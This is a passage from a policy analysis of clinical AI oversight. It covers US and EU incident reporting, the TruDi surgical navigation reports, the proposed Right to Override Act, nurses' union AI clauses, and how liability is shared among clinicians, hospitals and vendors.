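The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 803* (2021) requires a hospital to report deaths and serious injuries that a device "has or may have caused or contributed to", so the hospital does not need proof that the device was at fault. The ten days start when the hospital's medical personnel learn of the event, according to eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting* (2024). If a nurse's form takes a week to reach the safety office, half the time has gone. The hospital will often have to report before its reviewer has found the cause.

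A hospital does not have to report a loss of control that harms nobody. The man with pneumonia whose oxygen the software misread came to no harm, so reporting the fault through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, would be voluntary. If the software were a device, its manufacturer would probably have to report the malfunction, because a repeat could be fatal. The hospital can therefore also bring such a fault to the FDA's attention by telling the vendor.

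Hospitals can also share what they learn with one another. The de-identified, or "blinded", reports that the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend are voluntary, and can cover unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a major drop in performance after an update. The guidance names three possible routes:

- a patient safety organisation
- the Joint Commission's existing process for sentinel events, its term for the most serious safety events
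- a Health AI Registry that the coalition was planning when it released the guidance in September 2025

Suppose five hospitals each report one case in which a score misread the same type of oxygen machine. Each hospital might dismiss its own case as a fluke, but an organisation that received all five reports could see the pattern. To make this possible, the reports have to keep the product's name and version when everything that could identify the hospital is removed. A blinded report does not replace a required report to the FDA, and the vendor will not receive the findings unless somebody forwards them.

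According to the guidance, voluntary reporting lets hospitals learn without a regulatory burden that could stifle innovation. The coalition's members include technology companies (Coalition for Health AI, 2025), which have an interest in avoiding that burden. The argument could still be right, since hospitals may be more candid when a report cannot lead to punishment. But under a voluntary system, the hospitals that already look for problems will report the most.

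### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can submit an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

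The start dates changed in July 2026, when an amending law took effect. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, including Article 73 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices |
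| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems |

The amendment left the general start date unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms, so Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates. On that reading, Article 73 will require few reports about hospital software before December 2027. The hospital's own duty to inform the provider is in the same chapter as those rules, and the amendment postponed it too. A system on the market before its start date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

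Even after August 2028, Article 73 of the AI Act will cover few of the problems with AI medical devices. For these devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries. If an AI-controlled pump injures a patient, the manufacturer reports the injury under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. If diagnostic software systematically gives worse results for one ethnic group, the provider may have to report that under the AI Act. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that the two laws apply together. A locked score that has harmed nobody and infringed nobody's rights is not a serious incident under the Act, so European hospitals also need their own system for investigating complaints about such scores.

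### What the TruDi reports can show

Reuters' February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, shows how little reports to a regulator can establish by themselves. It concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

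The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the about three years the device was on the market before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid through the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

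Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies any causal link. It told Reuters the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them independently.

The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, but the number of operations is missing, so we can't tell whether the rate of reports per operation also rose. If surgeons used TruDi in 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 after it, the eight earlier reports and 100 later ones would both amount to two per 1,000 operations. If there were only 10,000 later operations, the rate would have risen from two to ten per 1,000.

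The counts have other weaknesses. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident and probably receives none for many others. Reports often lack detail, and the agency warns that they cannot be used alone to assign blame. News of a lawsuit may prompt doctors to report problems they would previously have ignored. A comparison of the periods before and after 2021 would also reflect any other changes in the product, its users or their patients.

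The company's denial does not settle the matter either, because a lack of credible evidence that the AI caused injuries does not show that it caused none. Investigators would need to know which version each surgeon was using, where the screen showed the instrument and where it actually was. They could then check whether the AI had calculated the position or only suggested a path. A court's protective order covers some of the evidence in the lawsuits, so outsiders cannot make these checks.

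Other AI devices present the same difficulty. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Others may also have involved software, because a doctor who sees a wrong reading may not know what caused it. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one. The company had data that the reports lacked, but it was also judging its own product.

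A ninefold rise in reports, with several accounts of the same kind of error, is still a good reason to investigate, and a hospital that uses TruDi should not wait for the courts before checking its own cases. National data would be easier to interpret if they also covered the uses that went well. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organisations. A similar registry for surgical navigation could record the software version and outcome of every operation, so that analysts could compare injury rates instead of numbers of reports.

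## The right to override in law, accreditation and labour contracts

A hospital can withdraw its own override policy, and a supervisor can ignore it, so clinicians' right to override is more secure if someone outside the hospital can enforce it. No US federal law yet gives clinicians a general right to override AI, but two senators have proposed one.

### The Right to Override Act

Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced U.S. Congress' *Right to Override Act* (2025) in the Senate on 9 October 2025 as bill S. 2997. It has no legal force. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025), which tracks the bill, lists three sponsors, all Democrats. At the end of August 2026, the only action it listed was the bill's referral to the Senate's health committee on the day of introduction. The bill will die if it does not pass both chambers before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A senator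 would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, possibly with different text.

The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to an AI output. The bill covers software that works from clinical guidelines as well as software that learns from data, so it would cover a simple rule-based alert.

The definition may not cover the rules that hospitals attach to alerts. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give a dialysis patient a large dose of fluid, objected to the treatment that the protocol required, not necessarily to the sepsis alert. If the software's output was only a risk score, his hospital could argue that he had overridden a protocol and that the bill did not protect him. If the screen also recommended fluids, his refusal would be an override of the output. A new version of the bill could settle this by covering any step that an output triggers.

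Under the bill, a decision counts as an override even if it does not change the patient's care. The required hospital policy partly makes up for this.

| Duty | What the bill would require of an employer |
|---|---|
| Policy | AI does not replace a clinician's independent judgement. Clinicians can override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient, and can report faulty or biased outputs |
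| Notice | Staff and their representatives know which AI is in use and that they may override it |
| Training | Staff learn how to use the AI, when and how to override it, how its makers developed it and where it may be biased |
| Committee | A committee meets at least quarterly, reviews how the policies are working and suggests improvements |
| Review | The employer considers the committee's findings and other feedback from clinicians |

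The committee must have at least as many non-managers as managers, and must include any union that represents the clinicians. This would give bedside staff a place in decisions that hospitals often make without them. However, the employer has to review the committee's suggestions but need not adopt them. The non-managers also need not be clinicians, so a hospital without a union could fill those seats with IT staff.

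The policy must also forbid sharing override data about a clinician, or about a group small enough to reveal who its members are. Exceptions cover explaining a decision to a patient and legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a breach of any law. The bill does not define "sharing". A manager who can already open the log might claim to have shared nothing, and a safety reviewer might be unable to get the name needed to investigate a nurse's complaint. The bill lets employers review the AI's performance but does not say whether they may use names to do so.

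### Retaliation and penalties

The bill would bar employers from punishing a clinician for an override that follows the policy. Prohibited punishments include dismissal, a worse schedule, a lost promotion, a poor performance review and, for doctors, loss of the right to admit patients. If Kaiser nurses received lower scores for going against software, as Pa Vue alleged, the bill would probably protect them. A separate rule protects people who complain, ask for help with an AI problem or discuss a possible violation with a co-worker.

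| Violation | Who could act | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Missing policy, training or committee | The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights | Civil fines |
| Punishing an override or a complaint | The Department of Labor | Up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for a repeat violation |
| Punishing an override | The clinician, in federal court | Up to three times actual damages, plus $5,000 to $20,000 |
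| Punishing a complaint | The clinician, in federal court | Up to three times actual damages, plus $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Any of these | A state attorney general | A court order, damages or civil penalties |

If a hospital dismisses a nurse for overriding an AI system once, and she loses $40,000 in pay before finding another job, a court could award her up to $120,000 in damages plus another $20,000 under the bill. It could also order the hospital to reinstate her and pay her legal fees. She could sue even if her employment contract required private arbitration. She could not sue merely because the hospital had no override policy, since the bill leaves such cases to the Office for Civil Rights and the states.

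### Arguments over the bill

The main argument for the bill is that clinicians now take a personal risk when they override an alert and almost none when they comply. Melissa Beebe believed she could be disciplined for skipping a blood test. Her hospital denied this, but its denial did not give her a right she could enforce. Union contracts can provide such a right, but many clinicians have no union. The bill would set a federal minimum for everyone and leave stronger state laws and union contracts in place.

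Employers could object to the cost. The bill has no exemption for small practices, so a doctor who employs one nurse and uses software that checks prescriptions would need a committee that meets every quarter. For large hospitals, training would cost more than the meetings. Two hours of training for 2,000 clinicians, at $60 an hour each, would cost $240,000, not including the cost of writing the course. A revised bill could exempt small employers from the committee and let vendors supply part of the training.

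Litigation is a harder problem, because some hospitals would probably tolerate poor practice to avoid a lawsuit. A hospital may want to discipline a doctor who has overridden dozens of correct warnings, but the bill allows an override whenever, "in the judgment of the health care professional", it suits the patient, and does not require that judgement to be reasonable. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. Once a worker shows that the override contributed to the punishment, the employer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Protecting only overrides that a competent colleague could have made in good faith would make hospitals less likely to tolerate poor practice, but clinicians would then have to worry about how a court might judge them.

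The bill could also slow the adoption of useful AI. A hospital might hesitate to introduce an alert that automatically calls the rapid response team, even though a study linked that design to fewer deaths. As systems become more accurate, more of the overrides protected by such a right will be mistakes. These are good reasons to let hospitals require a quick assessment after an alert, but not to let them punish a nurse who then declines a treatment that looks dangerous.

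### US federal rules on decision support

Current federal law deals with a related question, which is whether the clinician can check the software's reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for professionals falls outside FDA's device rules only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
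- It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains how the agency applies these conditions. It replaced a stricter 2022 version, under which FDA generally treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

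The fourth condition gives vendors a reason to disclose the basis for their software's recommendations. If a discharge tool displays the facts it used and the ones it lacked, such as whether the patient has stairs at home, the vendor may avoid device regulation and the clinician can see what is missing. In line with the ability condition for control, FDA has also treated software for urgent decisions as a device, because the clinician may have no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

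But the rule governs only what companies sell, so a hospital could still discipline nurses for disagreeing with software that shows its reasoning clearly. Device regulation does not give nurses a right to refuse either, although it can oblige the manufacturer to investigate their complaints. After the loosening of 2026, more software will also reach wards without FDA review, so hospitals will have to do more of their own testing.

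### State laws

States have gone further than Congress, mainly to protect patients.

| State law | In force since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Requires a licensed clinician, not AI alone, to make a health insurer's decision that care is medically unnecessary |
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Requires a notice on AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them |
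| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates |

All three laws rely on a clinician's review, but California's rule on messages could encourage superficial reviews because a reviewed message needs no notice.

Older employment laws may protect some overrides even though they don't mention AI. Section 741 of New York's Labor Law bars employers from retaliating against healthcare workers who refuse to take part in what they reasonably believe is improper patient care. This protection applies only if the practice breaks a law or rule and seriously threatens health, so a nurse who refuses to follow a lawful but unwise protocol may have no claim.

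In California, nurses tried to add protections in 2026. National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* reports that two bills sponsored by the union's California affiliate passed committee in April. The union said they would protect patients' safety and privacy and keep companies from escaping accountability. Committee approval is an early step and does not make either bill law. The governor had until 30 September to sign or veto the session's bills, and the state's legislative record will show the outcome.

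In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. National Nurses United warned that the order would endanger patients. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so hospitals must keep obeying state AI laws unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

### Oversight duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closer to meeting the five conditions of control than any of these American laws. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 sets duties for organisations that use them.

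| Condition of control | What Articles 14 and 26 require for high-risk AI |
|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly |
| Ability | The hospital chooses overseers with the necessary competence and training, and the design helps them stay alert to automation bias |
| Authority | The hospital gives overseers the necessary authority and support |
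| Means | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can interrupt the system |
| Effect | A stop button or similar procedure brings the system to a halt in a safe state |

Article 26 also requires hospitals to monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must tell affected staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

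These duties do not bind hospitals yet. Under the July 2026 amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. They will not apply to software that the Act does not class as high-risk.

The Act requires a hospital to give the overseer authority, but Article 26 sets no minimum time for each decision and no specific penalty for a manager who marks her down for overriding the system. A nurse in that position would have to rely on national employment law or a works agreement. The Right to Override Act has the opposite weakness, because it protects the clinician's job in detail but does not require anyone to build a stop button.

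### Joint Commission certification

Accreditation can affect American hospitals almost as strongly as law, because many rely on it to qualify for Medicare payments. The Joint Commission has not made AI oversight a condition of accreditation. When it published its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, it said a voluntary certification would follow, based on the guidance and more detailed playbooks.

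The guidance covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Several relate to oversight. Under governance, for example, a hospital needs people with suitable expertise who are responsible for its AI, and monitoring should continue after a tool goes live. But a clinician's right to override is not one of the seven areas. A hospital could have an active AI committee and good performance data and still require nurses to get permission before departing from an alert.

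Certification would be more useful to clinicians if assessors tested on the wards whether staff can control the AI. They could ask a night nurse to show how she would refuse an output, then trace the refusal through the other programs that use that output. They could also ask for an example of an override that turned out to be wrong and find out how the manager treated the person who made it.

### AI terms in nurses' contracts

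Unions have obtained some of the most specific override rights in the US. A union contract binds the hospital, and members can act without waiting for a regulator by filing a grievance, a formal complaint that may go to an arbitrator.

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified their first agreement on AI on 26 October 2026. It is part of a contract that covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners until October 2029 (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). The union says the agreement protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) links the agreement to healthcare workers' growing concern about AI in medical decisions.

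Linking AI to staffing ratios makes sense, because without that link a hospital could respect a nurse's judgement about each patient but use software to justify assigning her more patients. How much the agreement protects her will depend on whether she can override an output on her own, who decides if a manager objects, and what the hospital owes her if it breaks the agreement.

Other contracts give nurses different kinds of influence. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* describes three-year contracts at 17 HCA hospitals in 2024. Armstrong and Getty's *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike* (2026) summarises the terms that ended most of a strike in New York City.

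| Employer | AI term | When nurses can use it |
|---|---|---|
| HCA, 17 hospitals | Nurses have a say in how the hospital introduces new technology | Before or during introduction |
| Kaiser Permanente | Unions have a voice in all phases of AI adoption | Throughout |
| Mount Sinai, New York | The hospital notifies the union before introducing technology that affects nursing | Before introduction |
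| Montefiore, New York | Nurses may use clinical judgement to override AI-generated care decisions | At the bedside |
| Allegheny General, Pittsburgh | An AI agreement protects staffing ratios and clinical judgement | Depends on the procedure |

Only the Montefiore term clearly gives a nurse authority over an output in front of her. Notice and consultation come too early to help with a particular patient, and the parties can disagree about when they should happen. Kochan and colleagues' study of the Kaiser agreement found that participants had different ideas of "inception", the point at which the unions' involvement should begin. If managers take it to mean the launch and the union takes it to mean the first talks with a vendor, the union may join after the hospital has chosen the product.

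More New York hospitals are including AI terms in their labour contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that NewYork-Presbyterian's tentative deal with more than 4,000 nurses included AI safeguards for the first time.

### Montefiore and the limits of enforcement

The first public test of the Montefiore contract concerns job cuts. Nurses returned from the strike in February 2026, and on 28 May the hospital wrote to 12 of them that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. They worked in utilisation review, reading patients' records and showing insurers that the care was necessary. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says software from Datavant is replacing them. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the hospital calling this account "inaccurate and misleading".

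The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) describes two contract terms. One bars Montefiore from requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. The other requires a meeting to discuss ways to avoid the effects if AI diminishes staffing or undermines patient care. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) had described the deal as protecting nurses from losing their jobs to AI, but a duty to meet is weaker than that because a hospital could hold the meeting and still eliminate the jobs.

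The union's first grievance alleges that Montefiore did not even hold the meeting before it sent the notices. To win, the union may have to prove that Datavant's product is AI, and the evidence on this is mixed:

- Montefiore's executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, according to The Rupture Brief.
- A hospital spokesperson called it a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", but did not address whether it uses AI when Prism (2026) asked about it.
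- Datavant's website calls the company an AI platform, and Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) describes it as known for heavy use of AI in healthcare.
- Ajita Mathew, a Montefiore nurse, told the Bronx Times that managers had said Datavant was not AI. They said "someone" would select the records to send to the insurer, and she could not tell whether that meant a nurse or a machine.

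A company can sell AI products and still use ordinary software for a particular customer, so its website does not show whether that customer's service uses AI. But a hospital should not be able to escape an AI clause by not asking its vendor whether the product uses AI. Future contracts could require the hospital to find out and tell the union. They could also define AI by what it does, for example as any software or outside service that selects, scores or summarises patients' records. The U.S. Congress bill similarly defines AI broadly enough to include guideline-based rules.

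The two sides also disagree about whether the work is clinical. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) argues that if software replaces nurses' judgement, complicated cases may be overlooked and an insurer may never approve a surgery. Marilyn Shuler, who worked at Montefiore for 39 years, wants a licensed nurse to keep the final review. The hospital's description is fair if the tool only sends documents that a person has chosen, but if it selects the facts that support a patient's case, the work involves clinical judgement even though the result is paperwork. Comparing insurers' refusals before and after July would help show whether patients are worse off.

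The second grievance, which Labor Notes reported on 7 December, may be easier to prove. The nurses suspect that managers are doing work the contract reserves for union members. That claim does not depend on what Datavant's software is, and work records could show who handled each case. An ordinary clause about who does the work may therefore protect the nurses better than the new AI clause.

Staffing disputes show that contract terms can be enforced. Human Resources Director's *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (2026) reports that a court upheld the award in July 2026. A staffing ratio is easy to enforce because anyone can count the nurses on a shift. "Reasonable clinical decisions" is much vaguer, and an arbitrator would need the patient's record, the AI's output and evidence of what the manager ordered.

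Delay is another weakness. The Montefiore layoffs took effect on 12 July, and the nurses were filing a further grievance almost five months later. At NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist, NYSNA won contract language that stops the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, a practice the union says had significantly delayed grievances. A contract could also keep existing jobs and procedures in place until the arbitrator decides. Even a fast arbitrator would be too late for a bedside override, so the contract should let the nurse's decision stand during the shift and leave any dispute until afterwards.

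### Liability for following and for overriding

A clinician who has the right to override software is still responsible for the result. Suppose the software wrongly recommends discharging a patient, the doctor agrees, and he dies that night. His family can argue that a competent doctor would have noticed the error. If the software instead correctly recommends keeping him in hospital and the doctor sends him home anyway, the family can argue that she ignored a warning and use the override log as evidence.

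US courts generally judge a doctor by the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this makes it safest for doctors to use AI to confirm the care they would have given anyway. A doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI system takes a legal risk, even if the advice is better for the patient.

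In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge hypothetical doctors as jurors might. Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI recommendation for standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected its advice had no comparable advantage over those who accepted it. Real jurors hear experts and discuss the case, so they may decide differently.

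Unequal blame can distort a doctor's decision even if she is never sued. Let *q* be the chance, in her view, that the output is wrong, and suppose that either mistake would harm the patient equally. The patient is better off if she overrides whenever *q* is above 50%. But if she expects four times as much blame for a harmful override as for a harmful acceptance, overriding is safer for her only when

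*q* > 4 × (1 − *q*),

which means when she is more than 80% sure that the output is wrong. If she expects more blame for following the software, the threshold falls below 50% and she will override too often.

The Right to Override Act would remove only part of the pressure on a clinician deciding whether to override an AI system. It would stop her employer from punishing her for an override, but it states that it does not protect her from a malpractice or negligence claim. That is reasonable, since a patient injured by a careless override should not lose a claim because software was involved. The bill also allows override data in such cases, so a log could be used against her in court even when her manager is not allowed to see it.

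National Nurses United also argues that nurses' licences may be at stake when a model makes a mistake and both the hospital and the software company refuse liability. A licensing board can act separately from a court, so a nurse's career may still be at risk even if the employer pays all the damages.

### Proposals for sharing liability

Suppose the hospital had let the doctor herself release the prescribing software's block on her morphine order, and the repeated doses had injured the patient by slowing her breathing. The doctor would have overridden a correct output, but the software did not show her the new kidney result, and the hospital had no pharmacist available to explain it.

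| Proposal | Who would pay the patient | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep liability with the clinician | The doctor or her insurer | She has a reason to check carefully | She could not see the fact that mattered |
| Make the hospital pay first | The hospital | It chose the software, its settings and the night staffing | It may respond by restricting overrides |
| Make the vendor strictly liable for defects | The vendor, if the uninformative message was a defect | It can correct the message for every customer | It may blame the hospital's settings |
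| Divide the cost by contract | Whoever is liable to her, who then recovers a share from the other party | Hospitals and vendors can do it now | A large vendor may dictate the terms |
| Create a no-fault fund | A fund that hospitals and vendors finance | The patient need not prove who was careless | Careless organisations may pay no more than careful ones |

These proposals can be combined, and existing law already contains parts of several. US hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, though many doctors are independent contractors. Claims against software vendors are less certain to succeed, because American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. A vendor may also argue that the clinician was supposed to check the output. That defence is weak if the vendor sold the tool as saving the time that checking would take.

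The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves towards vendor liability by treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. A patient will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but will still have to show that a defect caused an injury. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive leaves claims against doctors and hospitals for negligent care to national law.

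For most decision support, it is probably best for the hospital to compensate the patient first and then recover the vendor's share under the contract between them. The patient would not have to work out whether a setting, a model or a missing pharmacist caused her injury, and the hospital has the logs to find out.

The clinician should remain liable when she had the information, time, authority and means to prevent the harm and a competent colleague would have done so. By that test, the doctor in the morphine example would probably not be liable, since most colleagues who saw the same screen made the same choice. A doctor who saw the new kidney result and released the block without reading it would be liable. When the hospital pays, it would have a financial reason to improve the screen, but also to forbid overrides that might cost it money, so clinicians would still need protection from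 retaliation.

Autonomous agents need a different rule because a clinician may never have seen the decision. If an agent renews the wrong prescription on its own, the doctor named on the policy had no chance to accept or reject it. The company that operates the agent and the hospital that authorised it should bear the cost, and their contract should specify how much each pays before the first patient uses the service. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get fair terms, so regulators could require proof of insurance before an agent is allowed to act alone.
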